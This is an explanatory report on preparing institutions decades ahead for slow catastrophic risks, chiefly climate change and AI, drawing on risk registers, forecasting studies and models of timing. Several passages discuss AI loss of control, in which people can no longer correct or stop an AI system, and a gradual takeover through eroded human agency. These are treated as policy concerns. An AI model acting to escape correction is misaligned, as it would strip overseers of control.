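# Preparing institutions decades ahead for slow-moving catastrophic risks, with climate change and AI as the main cases

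## What slow-moving risks are and why preparation can take decades

A slow-moving catastrophic risk is a danger of very large harm that builds over years or decades before the worst of it arrives. Climate change is the standard example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a more contested one. Preparing means having trained people, working agencies and legal powers in place by the time the response has to start. Those also take years to build, so a government can recognise a danger correctly and still respond too late.

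### Existential, catastrophic and slow-moving risk

A catastrophic risk threatens very large harm across a country or the world. It is also an existential risk if it could lead to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Neither term has a settled definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) writes of existential catastrophe that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to", and one open question is whether to measure the loss in expected value or in lost potential. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on extinction, describes global catastrophic risk as lacking "a single crisp definition", though most writers use the term for events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide.

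American law defines existential risk more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, limits the term to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore be existential under the broad definition but only catastrophic under the Act. The difference matters for AI because one outcome researchers fear is that humanity survives but loses control over its future.

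A risk is slow-moving if it builds up slowly, whether the harm itself arrives gradually or suddenly. For example, a sea wall can decay for thirty years and then give way in one night.

An institution's capabilities are the specific things it can do, such as closing a flood barrier or testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour. Its capacity is the people, money, authority and knowledge that make those capabilities possible. Much of the delay in preparation comes from building capacity. A city might buy a flood barrier and still lack engineers who can judge when to close it, or a law that lets them stop shipping while they do.

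### How a threat grows in plain view

A long build-up should help governments prepare for a risk, but often it does not. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call this pattern a "creeping crisis". Their working definition covers dangers to the things most of a society values, or to the systems that keep people alive. Such a danger develops over time and across places, and smaller events give early signs of it. Political and public attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities deal with it only partly or inadequately.

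The first part is a long incubation. Antibiotic resistance, one of the paper's examples, has no single start date. It has grown over many years through careless prescription, the use of antibiotics as a cure-all where health systems are weak, and bacterial mutation. A risk can also build slowly for a long time and then escalate rapidly. Boin and colleagues add, from the theory of complex systems, that a system close to its tipping point may be working at its best, so the last chance to intervene can come when nothing looks wrong.

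Precursor events are smaller shocks that occur as a slow-moving risk builds. For climate change, the paper's examples include unusually hot summers, Swedish forest fires, a fall in insect numbers and the loss of low-lying islands to the Indian Ocean. Each can be mistaken for a local problem with a local remedy. The remedy may make matters worse in the long run, because an official who deals well with a symptom removes the reason to look for the cause, and the threat keeps growing.

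Political attention often lags far behind a danger, even when the authorities have information about it. In the United States, people had been dying of AIDS for years, but the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned about violent drug gangs when an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. The next day, politicians professed shock and called for a broad campaign against organised crime.

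Societies respond inadequately for several reasons. Politicians may have no solution to offer, or may fear that acting now would expose earlier neglect. People also often value and depend on the source of the problem, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars. Boin and colleagues conclude that a society can collectively recognise a creeping crisis and still choose to live with it, treating outbreaks as they come. They distinguish creeping crises, which are new, uncertain and could mobilise an entire society, from familiar, chronic problems such as poverty or congested roads.

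The concept of a creeping crisis has limits for planning ahead. Its definition requires an inadequate response, which excludes slow threats that governments handled well. A collection of creeping crises will therefore contain mostly failures and cannot show which preparations work. The paper lists successful management among its open questions. The definition also includes threats that build over months, including COVID-19, while the risks in this report take years or decades. The concept does explain why institutions have less useful warning time than it appears. Experts may have seen the danger for twenty years, but the time available to a ministry starts when somebody with authority accepts what they say.

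### The 2015 argument for building capacity early

Officials who accept a distant warning may still have a good reason to wait, because nobody yet knows what to do. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, published an essay about this objection in December 2015, *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*.

The essay acknowledges that smarter-than-human AI, atomically precise manufacturing and some other technologies did not yet exist in 2015, so people could not know what form they would take, what would make them less risky or whom they would need to persuade. It also acknowledges that an hour spent working directly on a risk probably becomes more valuable as the critical moment approaches. For example, people could influence nuclear weapons policy directly in the 1940s and 1950s, but hardly could in the 1920s.

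But they could have built capacity, and the essay's case rests on how long that takes. It names six investments that it expects to need decades:

- training experts in a field of security policy;
- building the credibility, contacts and concrete proposals that allow rapid policy change when the moment comes;
- training leading researchers in a new technology, who can then shape its direction;
- improving international relations and controls on the spread of weapons;
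- improving forecasting and decision-making in governments, intelligence agencies and armed forces;
- building well-run organisations to do all of this, along with funders who understand them.

To show why early preparation matters, the essay imagines a memo in 2050 announcing that smarter-than-human AI will arrive within five years. Funding could start that week, but it would take longer to train experienced negotiators and build trust between scientists and the ministers who have to act on their advice. A parliament could pass a bill quickly, but someone would need to have drafted a sensible one beforehand.

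80,000 Hours gives no measurements to support the word "decades", which is the weak point in its argument. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had made a related case a year earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that general-purpose resources such as political influence and money are worth building early, because people can redirect them if the danger differs from the one they expected. He was more cautious about how long preparation takes. He thought some research has to proceed in stages, each building on the last, but the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

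Ord's later experience points to somewhat longer periods. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found AI governance, a field Ord had not heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also allows about five years for a book to go from plan to real influence. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that some kinds of capacity take five or ten years to build. Decades seem more plausible for relations between states and for things that accumulate over a whole career, such as seniority in a government department. A planner would do better to estimate each of the six items separately than to apply one figure to all of them.

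### When to begin

The timing rule that follows from this is simple arithmetic. Lead time is the time from deciding to build something to having it work. Warning time is the time between recognising a risk and needing the response. Before the lead time can start, somebody has to reach the decision, and that takes time as well. Preparation has to begin, at the latest, when the time to decide plus the lead time equals the time left before the response is needed. For a government that intends to wait for a clear warning, the time left will be the warning time, and so:

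shortfall = time to decide + lead time − warning time

If the result is zero or less, waiting for the warning is safe. If it is positive, the response will be late by that many years, so work should have started that many years before the warning.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country needs 5 years to legislate for a new agency and then 15 years to train the senior experts who will run it, but can expect only 5 years of warning. Preparation takes 20 years, so the shortfall is 15 years. If the warning is the 2050 memo, the response is needed in 2055. A government that starts when the memo arrives will have its law in 2055 and its experts in 2070. To be ready on time, it would have had to start in 2035, 15 years before the memo.

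Passing an emergency law in one year instead of five would cut the shortfall only to 11 years. Starting the training while the legislature is still debating would cut it to 10, because the two periods would overlap. Neither closes the gap, because most of it is the time people need to become experienced. If a law could pass in a year, a reserve of people who already have ten of the fifteen years of training and experience would cut the shortfall to one year (1 + 5 − 5).

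In practice, the date of need is uncertain. A planner who works back from the median forecast date accepts a one-in-two chance of not being ready. It is safer to work back from an early date that still has a serious probability. The same reasoning supports the 2015 essay's advice, which could otherwise seem excessive, that some people should start at once if a dangerous technology might arrive within 80 years. Even if preparation takes only 20 years, a technology that might arrive within 80 years could arrive within 25.

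### Climate change and AI as test cases

Climate change requires a response long before the worst harm occurs. The Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters* points out that cutting emissions is not an effective way to lower temperatures that have already risen. It also reports the economist Martin Weitzman's worry that uncertainty on this scale may prevent agreement until the risks are more apparent, by which time the solutions may no longer work.

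For this reason, the case for delaying direct work never fitted climate change well. In 2015, 80,000 Hours singled out climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as problems on which people could do about as much then as they could later. Capacity was still worth building, but alongside emissions cuts.

A separate dispute is whether climate change is an existential risk. The 2022 Act includes "sudden and severe changes to the climate" among its examples of global catastrophic and existential threats, and it required a federal assessment of such dangers. The research organisation RAND produced it as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). Roger Pielke Jr., in AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, notes that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk, and he reads it as finding significant consequences that are local and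 regional. Luke Kemp (2023) puts more weight on tipping points and on unlikely but extreme outcomes. He argues that many ecological risks look worse the more scientists learn about them. He considers his best evidence to be how the "reasons for concern" have changed across successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

Kemp's pattern is a good reason to distrust a reassuring estimate, but it does not by itself show how climate change could cause extinction. Whether extinction is possible affects how climate change ranks against other dangers, but the risk of a catastrophe short of extinction already justifies decades of preparation.

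AI has moved the other way, from distant to possibly near. When Ord wrote in 2014, a survey of 174 experts had put the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. A 20-year programme begun in 2015 would have finished in 2035, before both dates. By March 2026, Ord's median for AI able to change civilisation drastically was 2038, and others expected it much sooner. A 20-year programme begun in 2026 would finish in 2046, eight years after his median. Ord still warns against planning only for early arrival. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he said human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, which would leave time for projects of five or ten years.

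One version of the AI risk also stays slow. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who contributed to the federal assessment, told a RAND panel in 2024 that AI "might be a slow-moving catastrophe" like climate change, a series of incremental harms that wear down institutions and people's control over their lives. He has since worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon on a model of how that loss of human agency could unfold, which he discusses in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). This closely fits the creeping crisis, including the dependence on the thing that does the damage. It is also the hardest case for the timing rule, which needs a date by which the response must be ready. Gradual erosion has no such date, and it weakens the institutions that would have to notice it and respond.

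## How to identify a slow risk before the harm is visible

The timing rule only helps once somebody has recognised a risk. Governments can make recognition routine by scanning widely, working out how the harm would happen, finding measurable early signs, assessing likelihood and impact, naming an owner and setting a review date. Britain has followed most of these steps for years, and the United States legislated for its own version in 2022, but slow risks have been hard to fit into both systems.

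### From a first scan to a review date

Insect-borne disease is a useful example because it is still a small problem in England. The UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers health threats over the next five years. According to the Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*, the agency gave diseases spread by insects and similar carriers lower scores for likelihood and impact, but expects them to matter more as conditions in Britain become more suitable for them.

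An organisation scanning for such a risk has to look beyond its own records. Health officials, for instance, would need to look at climate projections and the trade in used tyres, which can carry mosquito eggs between countries. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, found that many organisations look mainly inward. Internal assessment is the most common method, and only just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers. Only 3.4% of practitioners named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although the British government ranks a pandemic among the country's most severe risks.

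Recent events also draw attention away from distant risks. The World Economic Forum tries to correct for this in *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) by asking more than 1,300 experts separately about risks in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036. But respondents can report only the dangers they already have in mind.

The next task is to write down the chain of events from cause to harm. For a mosquito-borne virus, warmer weather might let a new mosquito species survive the English winter. An infected traveller might then arrive, and local mosquitoes that bite that person could pass the virus to others. At each link, institutions can look for something to measure and a way to intervene.

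Planners can go wrong by assuming that the next disaster will work like the last. Before 2023 the British government based its main pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, as it acknowledges in its *National Risk Register 2025 edition*. Its 2015 scenario for a new infectious disease, in the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, was about 2,000 infections and 100 deaths, compared with up to 750,000 deaths for pandemic flu. COVID-19 was a new disease, but it spread on the scale of the flu scenario.

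Once the mechanism is clear, the planner looks for precursors. A good precursor measures a link in the causal chain and changes well before the harm does. Health officials could count mosquito eggs in traps at ports, the weeks each year warm enough for transmission, and infections caught locally in northern France. The usual mistake is to count whatever is easiest to count, such as press reports of AI incidents. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that these reports can give early warning but are an incomplete measure of harm, because coverage varies with the theme and over time.

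Likelihood and impact need separate estimates, since a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can cause the same average harm. The period an estimate covers matters as much as the number, because short-term estimates of a slow risk can stay close to zero for decades even when the risk needs work today.

The owner should be a single named department with the expertise to follow the risk and the authority to act on it, because when several departments share a risk, each can assume that another is watching. But a single owner may be assessing the results of its own policies, so outside experts need a chance to challenge the score.

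Finally, the owner sets a review date. The review should come before the risk could change substantially, and sooner if a precursor changes a lot.

### How far ahead the British register looks

The British government assesses the most serious risks to the country in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. The public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the process. A lead department owns each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the work.

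Departments assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations, rather than every form the risk could take. They score its impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, adds a confidence rating for the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind each score.

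The register assesses no risk over more than five years. For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, they use two years because those threats change faster. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the same two periods. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* gives the horizon as two years. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, gave it as "two-five years", which is shorthand for the two fixed periods.

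The 0.2% figure can also mislead because it is the upper edge of the lowest band, and the published method sets no numerical minimum. The Record noted that an earlier edition included a release of radiation from an overseas nuclear site, which the government gave a less than 0.2% chance. A 0.2% chance over five years is about one chance in 2,500 each year.

In practice, the instruction to discard highly unlikely variations sets a minimum likelihood, so a pandemic can stay on the register while its worst conceivable form is left out. This makes sense for a local emergency planner, who cannot prepare for every extreme. For catastrophic risk it is a serious limitation, because the unlikely variations may contain most of the potential harm.

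The five-year horizon matters more for slow risks. Suppose scientists expect a danger to arrive in 2045 and the response takes 15 years to build, so work has to start by 2030. A five-year assessment would put the likelihood near zero until 2040. A department that waited until then to start work would be ready in 2055, ten years late.

### Chronic risks and AI loss of control

The British government assesses long-running pressures, which it calls chronic risks, separately from acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The 2020 risk register included chronic risks, but the government dropped them from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. The replacement, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), did not come out until 8 July 2025 and was the government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks.

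The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. It lists one of the 26, end-to-end encryption, without analysing it, because the government was still reviewing it. Officials used foresight instead of probabilities, reasoning that conventional probability estimates work less well for pressures that are continuous and affect whole systems. They gathered evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks could worsen one another.

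Organisations can use a version of the same exercise. A mixed group picks several chronic risks, writes a short scenario in which they combine, and traces the consequences 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years ahead. It then decides what to change, continue or stop. This can expose problems that a five-year score would miss, but it gives a minister no basis for ranking climate change against foodborne disease, which has the same kind of entry. According to the document, its examples of mitigation may not represent current policy. Ministers promised a new edition before the end of the present Parliament.

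Both assessments can miss a risk that builds up over years and then becomes an emergency within hours. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, could develop this way, and it is one of the gravest AI dangers that researchers discuss. The AI chapter of the chronic analysis covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, lost jobs, an arms race and the possibility that AI might help somebody design a biological weapon, but it has no loss-of-control scenario.

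In February 2026 Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next National Risk Register would include an AI loss-of-control scenario. In his written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did not commit to including one. He replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

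The July 2026 edition raised the number of risks from 89 to 95. Defence Online (2026) counted seven additions and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The new entries include cyber attacks on water, data and police systems, interference in democracy, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Neither Defence Online nor the UK government's guide lists loss of control among the additions. The guide still presents AI as a chronic risk and mainly discusses how it makes other emergencies worse, for example by automating cyber attacks.

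Loss of control therefore has an owner, which is an important step. But as a chronic risk, it does not get the public worst-case scenario, likelihood band and list of capabilities needed to respond that an acute risk gets. The government's plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and mass casualties, would also help in an AI emergency, but they would not supply people who know how to contain an AI system.

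Climate tipping points, beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse, face the same obstacle. Asked in September 2025 how the register had taken account of them, Jarvis answered that it focuses on acute risks and that officials consider climate change as something that can make those risks worse. The register has separate entries for floods and heatwaves, but a tipping point that might take decades to play out fits poorly into a five-year emergency scenario.

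### The American 30-year assessment

Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the U.S. Code requires experts to estimate the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It also requires a comprehensive list of possible threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood", whereas a British department can discard the unlikely extremes. Finally, it requires a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years.

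The law set a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the first report. RAND published its assessment about ten months late, at the end of October 2024, according to the date Roger Pielke Jr. gives for AEI. Willis and colleagues examined six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they described the possible consequences, the causes, the likelihood where they could estimate it, and the probable direction of change. They then compared the threats by how widely the harm would spread and how good the evidence was.

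They chose not to focus on probabilities, and their results show why a single combined probability would have meant little. The geological record supports an estimate of one supereruption about every 15,000 years, or roughly a 0.03% chance over five years and 0.2% over thirty. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Adding estimates of such different quality would produce a total that depended almost entirely on which nuclear estimate the analyst chose.

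Willis and colleagues considered 2°C of warming likely, and catastrophic locally or regionally but not globally. They put the chance of warming above 4°C at under 1%, but said the outcomes could be catastrophic. A British worst-case scenario might leave out such an unlikely variation.

On AI, they called the likelihood of catastrophe deeply uncertain. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and could not say with confidence how much the risk would change. In their summary of ways to reduce each risk, they marked response and recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because nobody knows what path it would take. That fits the evidence, but it does not help anyone who has to build a response years ahead. Because the mechanism is unclear, institutions have reason to prepare for several possible ones.

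For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the research group MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A 10% chance over five years falls in the same band as a pandemic on the British scale.

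The comparison needs care because "catastrophic" in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A large financial failure could meet the second threshold without setting back civilisation. The figures are also averages of opinion, not frequencies of past events. They show that experts considered serious harm plausible within five years, which is enough to justify close monitoring, but they cannot fill the gap in evidence that RAND found.

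For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers questioned 24 American experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts grew more sceptical with each round, and the findings suggested that comprehensive federal action on catastrophic AI risk was unlikely in the near term. AI nevertheless became a major theme of the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

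The next report under the Act is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes, because the likelihood of an eruption hardly changes in that time, but most of the warning signs for AI could appear and stop being useful between two reports.

### The evidence dilemma

RAND recommended that governments develop plans once adequate evidence supports the assessments, and that they adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. These recommendations conflict if adequate evidence becomes available only when the harm occurs.

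The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews research on general-purpose AI, describes an "evidence dilemma". As Xavier explains it, a government that acts too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while one that waits for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* says Britain's AI Security Institute published the report with the support of more than 30 nations.

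A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

A government can make good decisions about risk even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and would prevent all of a £100 billion loss. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, a government facing 50 such risks would, on average, act unnecessarily on 49 of them, but it would spend £50 billion to prevent £100 billion of damage.

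Early action may have a low *e* when nobody understands the mechanism. If the same measure would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises from 1% to 4%. Research can raise *e*, which is a reason to wait, but delay can lower it again by leaving the measure too little time to work.

The formula has two limitations. With an existential risk, *L* is so large that almost any tiny probability would seem to justify almost any expense, so the answer depends on numbers nobody can check. *C* also has to include the loss of trust after a false alarm, which may make the next warning less effective.

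Xavier proposes acting now on documented harms, such as fraud, and deciding in advance what conditions would trigger stricter controls on risks that are still emerging. This reduces the dilemma but does not remove it, because somebody still has to choose the conditions before the evidence is complete. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested his framework empirically.

### False alarms and missed warnings

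The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known attempt to learn from past warnings. The first volume, in 2001, contained 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In many of them, somebody had given a credible warning decades before governments acted. A second volume, in 2013, added 20 more cases.

The second volume also addressed the objection that precaution produces too many false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation or unfounded fear. They judged only four to be false alarms: food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, the southern corn leaf blight and the American swine flu scare of 1976. Most of the others involved a real risk or a question scientists had not settled.

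The four false alarms among 88 cases can't be used to estimate how often early warnings prove false, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of disputed cases. A warning that faded without leading to regulation or controversy had little chance of getting onto that list. They also didn't count unsettled cases as false alarms, which favours precaution. The agency's main case studies aren't a fair test either, since it mostly chose hazards already known to have caused harm. A reader who starts from a known hazard such as asbestos and looks back will find the correct warnings and overlook similar ones that proved false.

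The studies show that governments have repeatedly ignored good evidence for decades, and that some well-known claims of overreaction are not supported by the evidence. But planners cannot use them to estimate what proportion of today's warnings to believe. The studies also deal mainly with health and environmental hazards, where scientists could measure exposure and damage. Warnings about AI systems that do not yet exist are harder to check.

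Acting on a false alarm can do harm. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and halted the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. Stockpiling the vaccine while watching for spread would have kept most of the protection with less risk. When a warning is weak, measures that a government can reverse or hold in reserve are safer than irreversible ones.

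### What long-range forecasts can contribute

Planners working decades ahead also need to know how far to trust forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Their accuracy fell towards chance for events around five years away, so such predictions are a poor basis for a plan that depends on who will govern a country in 2045.

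Some slow changes are more predictable than others. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues compared forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 with what happened over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, even though both kinds of change are rare.

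Forecasts do best when a well-understood physical mechanism drives the change. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations. The number rose to 14 after correcting for errors in the modellers' assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate, so the physics was more reliable than the guesses about what people would do.

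AI has no equivalent set of equations, and experienced forecasters have underestimated its progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This shows how quickly a low estimate can become outdated, though one question cannot establish a general bias.

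These differences should affect how often an owner reviews a risk. Sea-level projections can guide a coastal plan for years between major revisions. For AI, Xavier suggests that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months, along with incidents, near misses and the tasks that AI systems can now do alone.

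## How to divide work between now and later

The timing rule gives the latest date one project can start, but a ministry or foundation with a fixed budget also has to choose between projects. Money spent on researching a danger this year cannot also be spent on training people who might do better research in ten years. Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, is a common starting point for that choice. Much of the later debate is about whether his advice holds when nobody knows the deadline.

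### Why the value of work depends on its date

Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on the year someone does it. One effect, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the less anyone can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to reduce it. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most serious risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases, nobody could blame her for not knowing, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more about what was needed.

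He set four effects against this one:

- Course setting is work that checks or changes the direction of a whole effort. It is worth more early, before people have spent years going the wrong way.
- Self-improvement gives a person or an organisation a lasting benefit for little upkeep. Somebody who takes a degree at 22 has longer to use it than somebody who takes it at 50. For organisations, Ord thought that reducing the risk of collapse was particularly important.
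- Growth turns an hour of work now into several hours later. Savings that earn a few per cent a year above inflation pay for twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can do much better, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may be similar. Ord was least sure of this effect.

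Recruitment grows quickly only until most of the people who are easy to reach have joined, then levels off. A movement that expands too fast may also lose its original values or fall apart.

Ord concluded that more of the early effort should go to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and more of the later effort to research on specific risks. The best career advice could likewise change over the decades, from recruiting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. He thought it quite plausible that research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value of research done later, and that early growth or course setting has ten times as much. If he meant both comparisons to use the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research. He offered no data for either figure, and the case for delaying research is much weaker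 if the figures are wrong.

Nearsightedness is severe for AI, because the systems that matter may work quite differently from today's, but mild for climate change, because scientists have understood the cause for decades. Waiting to cut emissions also does lasting damage, since much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

### What early research can teach

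Ord thought some specialist research should be done early. He wrote that it is necessary to find out whether a risk is credible, and that it can give a new field academic standing. It can also keep donors and recruits from losing interest, as they do when everything stays abstract for too long. He counted all of these as contributions to course setting and growth.

One reader's reply to the essay put more weight on the benefits of starting practical work now. An organisation that does interesting research attracts people who want to do research, rather than people who only like discussing it. Practical attempts also expose problems that theory would miss, as software developers find when they try out a rough version. And a movement may disband or its members may lose interest before the ideal moment comes.

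If early research mainly produces knowledge and recruits, it makes sense to start several small projects, publish the results and drop the unpromising ones. A government that expects to need an AI testing agency in ten years could have ten people test today's models. Their findings would soon be out of date, but they would gain experience of running tests, which would stay useful for longer and which a planning committee would not get.

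Another exchange under the essay was about whether starting early helps. People who start early can solve the easiest problems, but that leaves only harder ones for those who come later, so the world may gain little from the head start. It does gain if early work attracts more work. Two models that Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt published the following year differ mainly in whether early work has this effect.

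### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord was writing when experts expected roughly human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what should change if it might come much sooner. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives in five years, while many others will have a chance to work on one that arrives in 2060. He compared a scenario in which human-level AI arrives by 2035 with one in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085.

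His models start from a problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose it might need anything from 10 researcher-years to 100,000, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. There are four steps, so every tenfold increase in effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 takes another 900, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes another 9,000 for the same gain. The chance of success therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of total resources, *r*:

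chance of success = constant + *c* × ln *r*

The benefit of one extra unit of work is the slope of this curve, *c*/*r*. A researcher-year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years in total as on one that will receive 1,000. The constant *c* depends on how many tenfold steps the difficulty might span. If the range is six steps for one problem and three for another, *c* differs only by a factor of two, so Cotton-Barratt left it out of the simple version.

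The value of extra work on a scenario, *v*, is the probability of facing that scenario, *p*, multiplied by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. To allow for nearsightedness, he also multiplied by *n*, the relevance of work done today. That gives *v* = *p* × *n* / *r* for each scenario, and dividing one by the other gives:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

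A result above 1 favours work on the early scenario. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- *p*(S)/*p*(L) is the probability of the early scenario divided by that of the later one. The median of eight estimates was 0.22, equivalent to an 18% chance of the early scenario if AI arrives in one of the two periods.
- *n*(S)/*n*(L) is the relevance of today's work to the early scenario divided by its relevance to the later one. The median of five estimates was 1.5.
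- *r*(L)/*r*(S) is the total work the later problem would receive before AI arrived, divided by the total for the early problem. The median of five estimates was 10.

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The early scenario was much less likely, but an extra hour spent on it was worth about three times as much, because so few other people would have time to work on it.

This direct-value model assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model goes to the other extreme and assumes that total work grows exponentially from the work already done. If *h* is all the work done so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/*h*, and the total stays higher by that fraction as it grows. Success depends on the logarithm of the total, so the benefit is *c*/*h*, whatever the date. The comparison becomes:

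*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

The median estimate of *h*(L)/*h*(S) was 3, so the later scenario had already received three times as much work. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

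Other inputs can reverse either answer. In the table below, every row after the first is an illustration.

| Inputs | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimates from 2015 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Both scenarios equally likely, other medians unchanged | 15 | 3 |
| Later scenario receives only 1.4 times the resources, other medians unchanged | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Lowest estimate of every ratio | 0.12 | 0.17 |
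| Highest estimate of every ratio | 153 | 17 |

The equal-likelihood row matters most now, because forecasters give early dates much more probability than they did in 2015. With that change alone, both models favour the early scenario. But the direct-value result ranges from 0.12 to 153 and rests on the opinions of a few researchers at one institute, so the table is too uncertain to set a budget. Cotton-Barratt drew a safer conclusion, that neither scenario is so much more valuable that planners can ignore the other. He suggested separate efforts for each and more research on the ratios.

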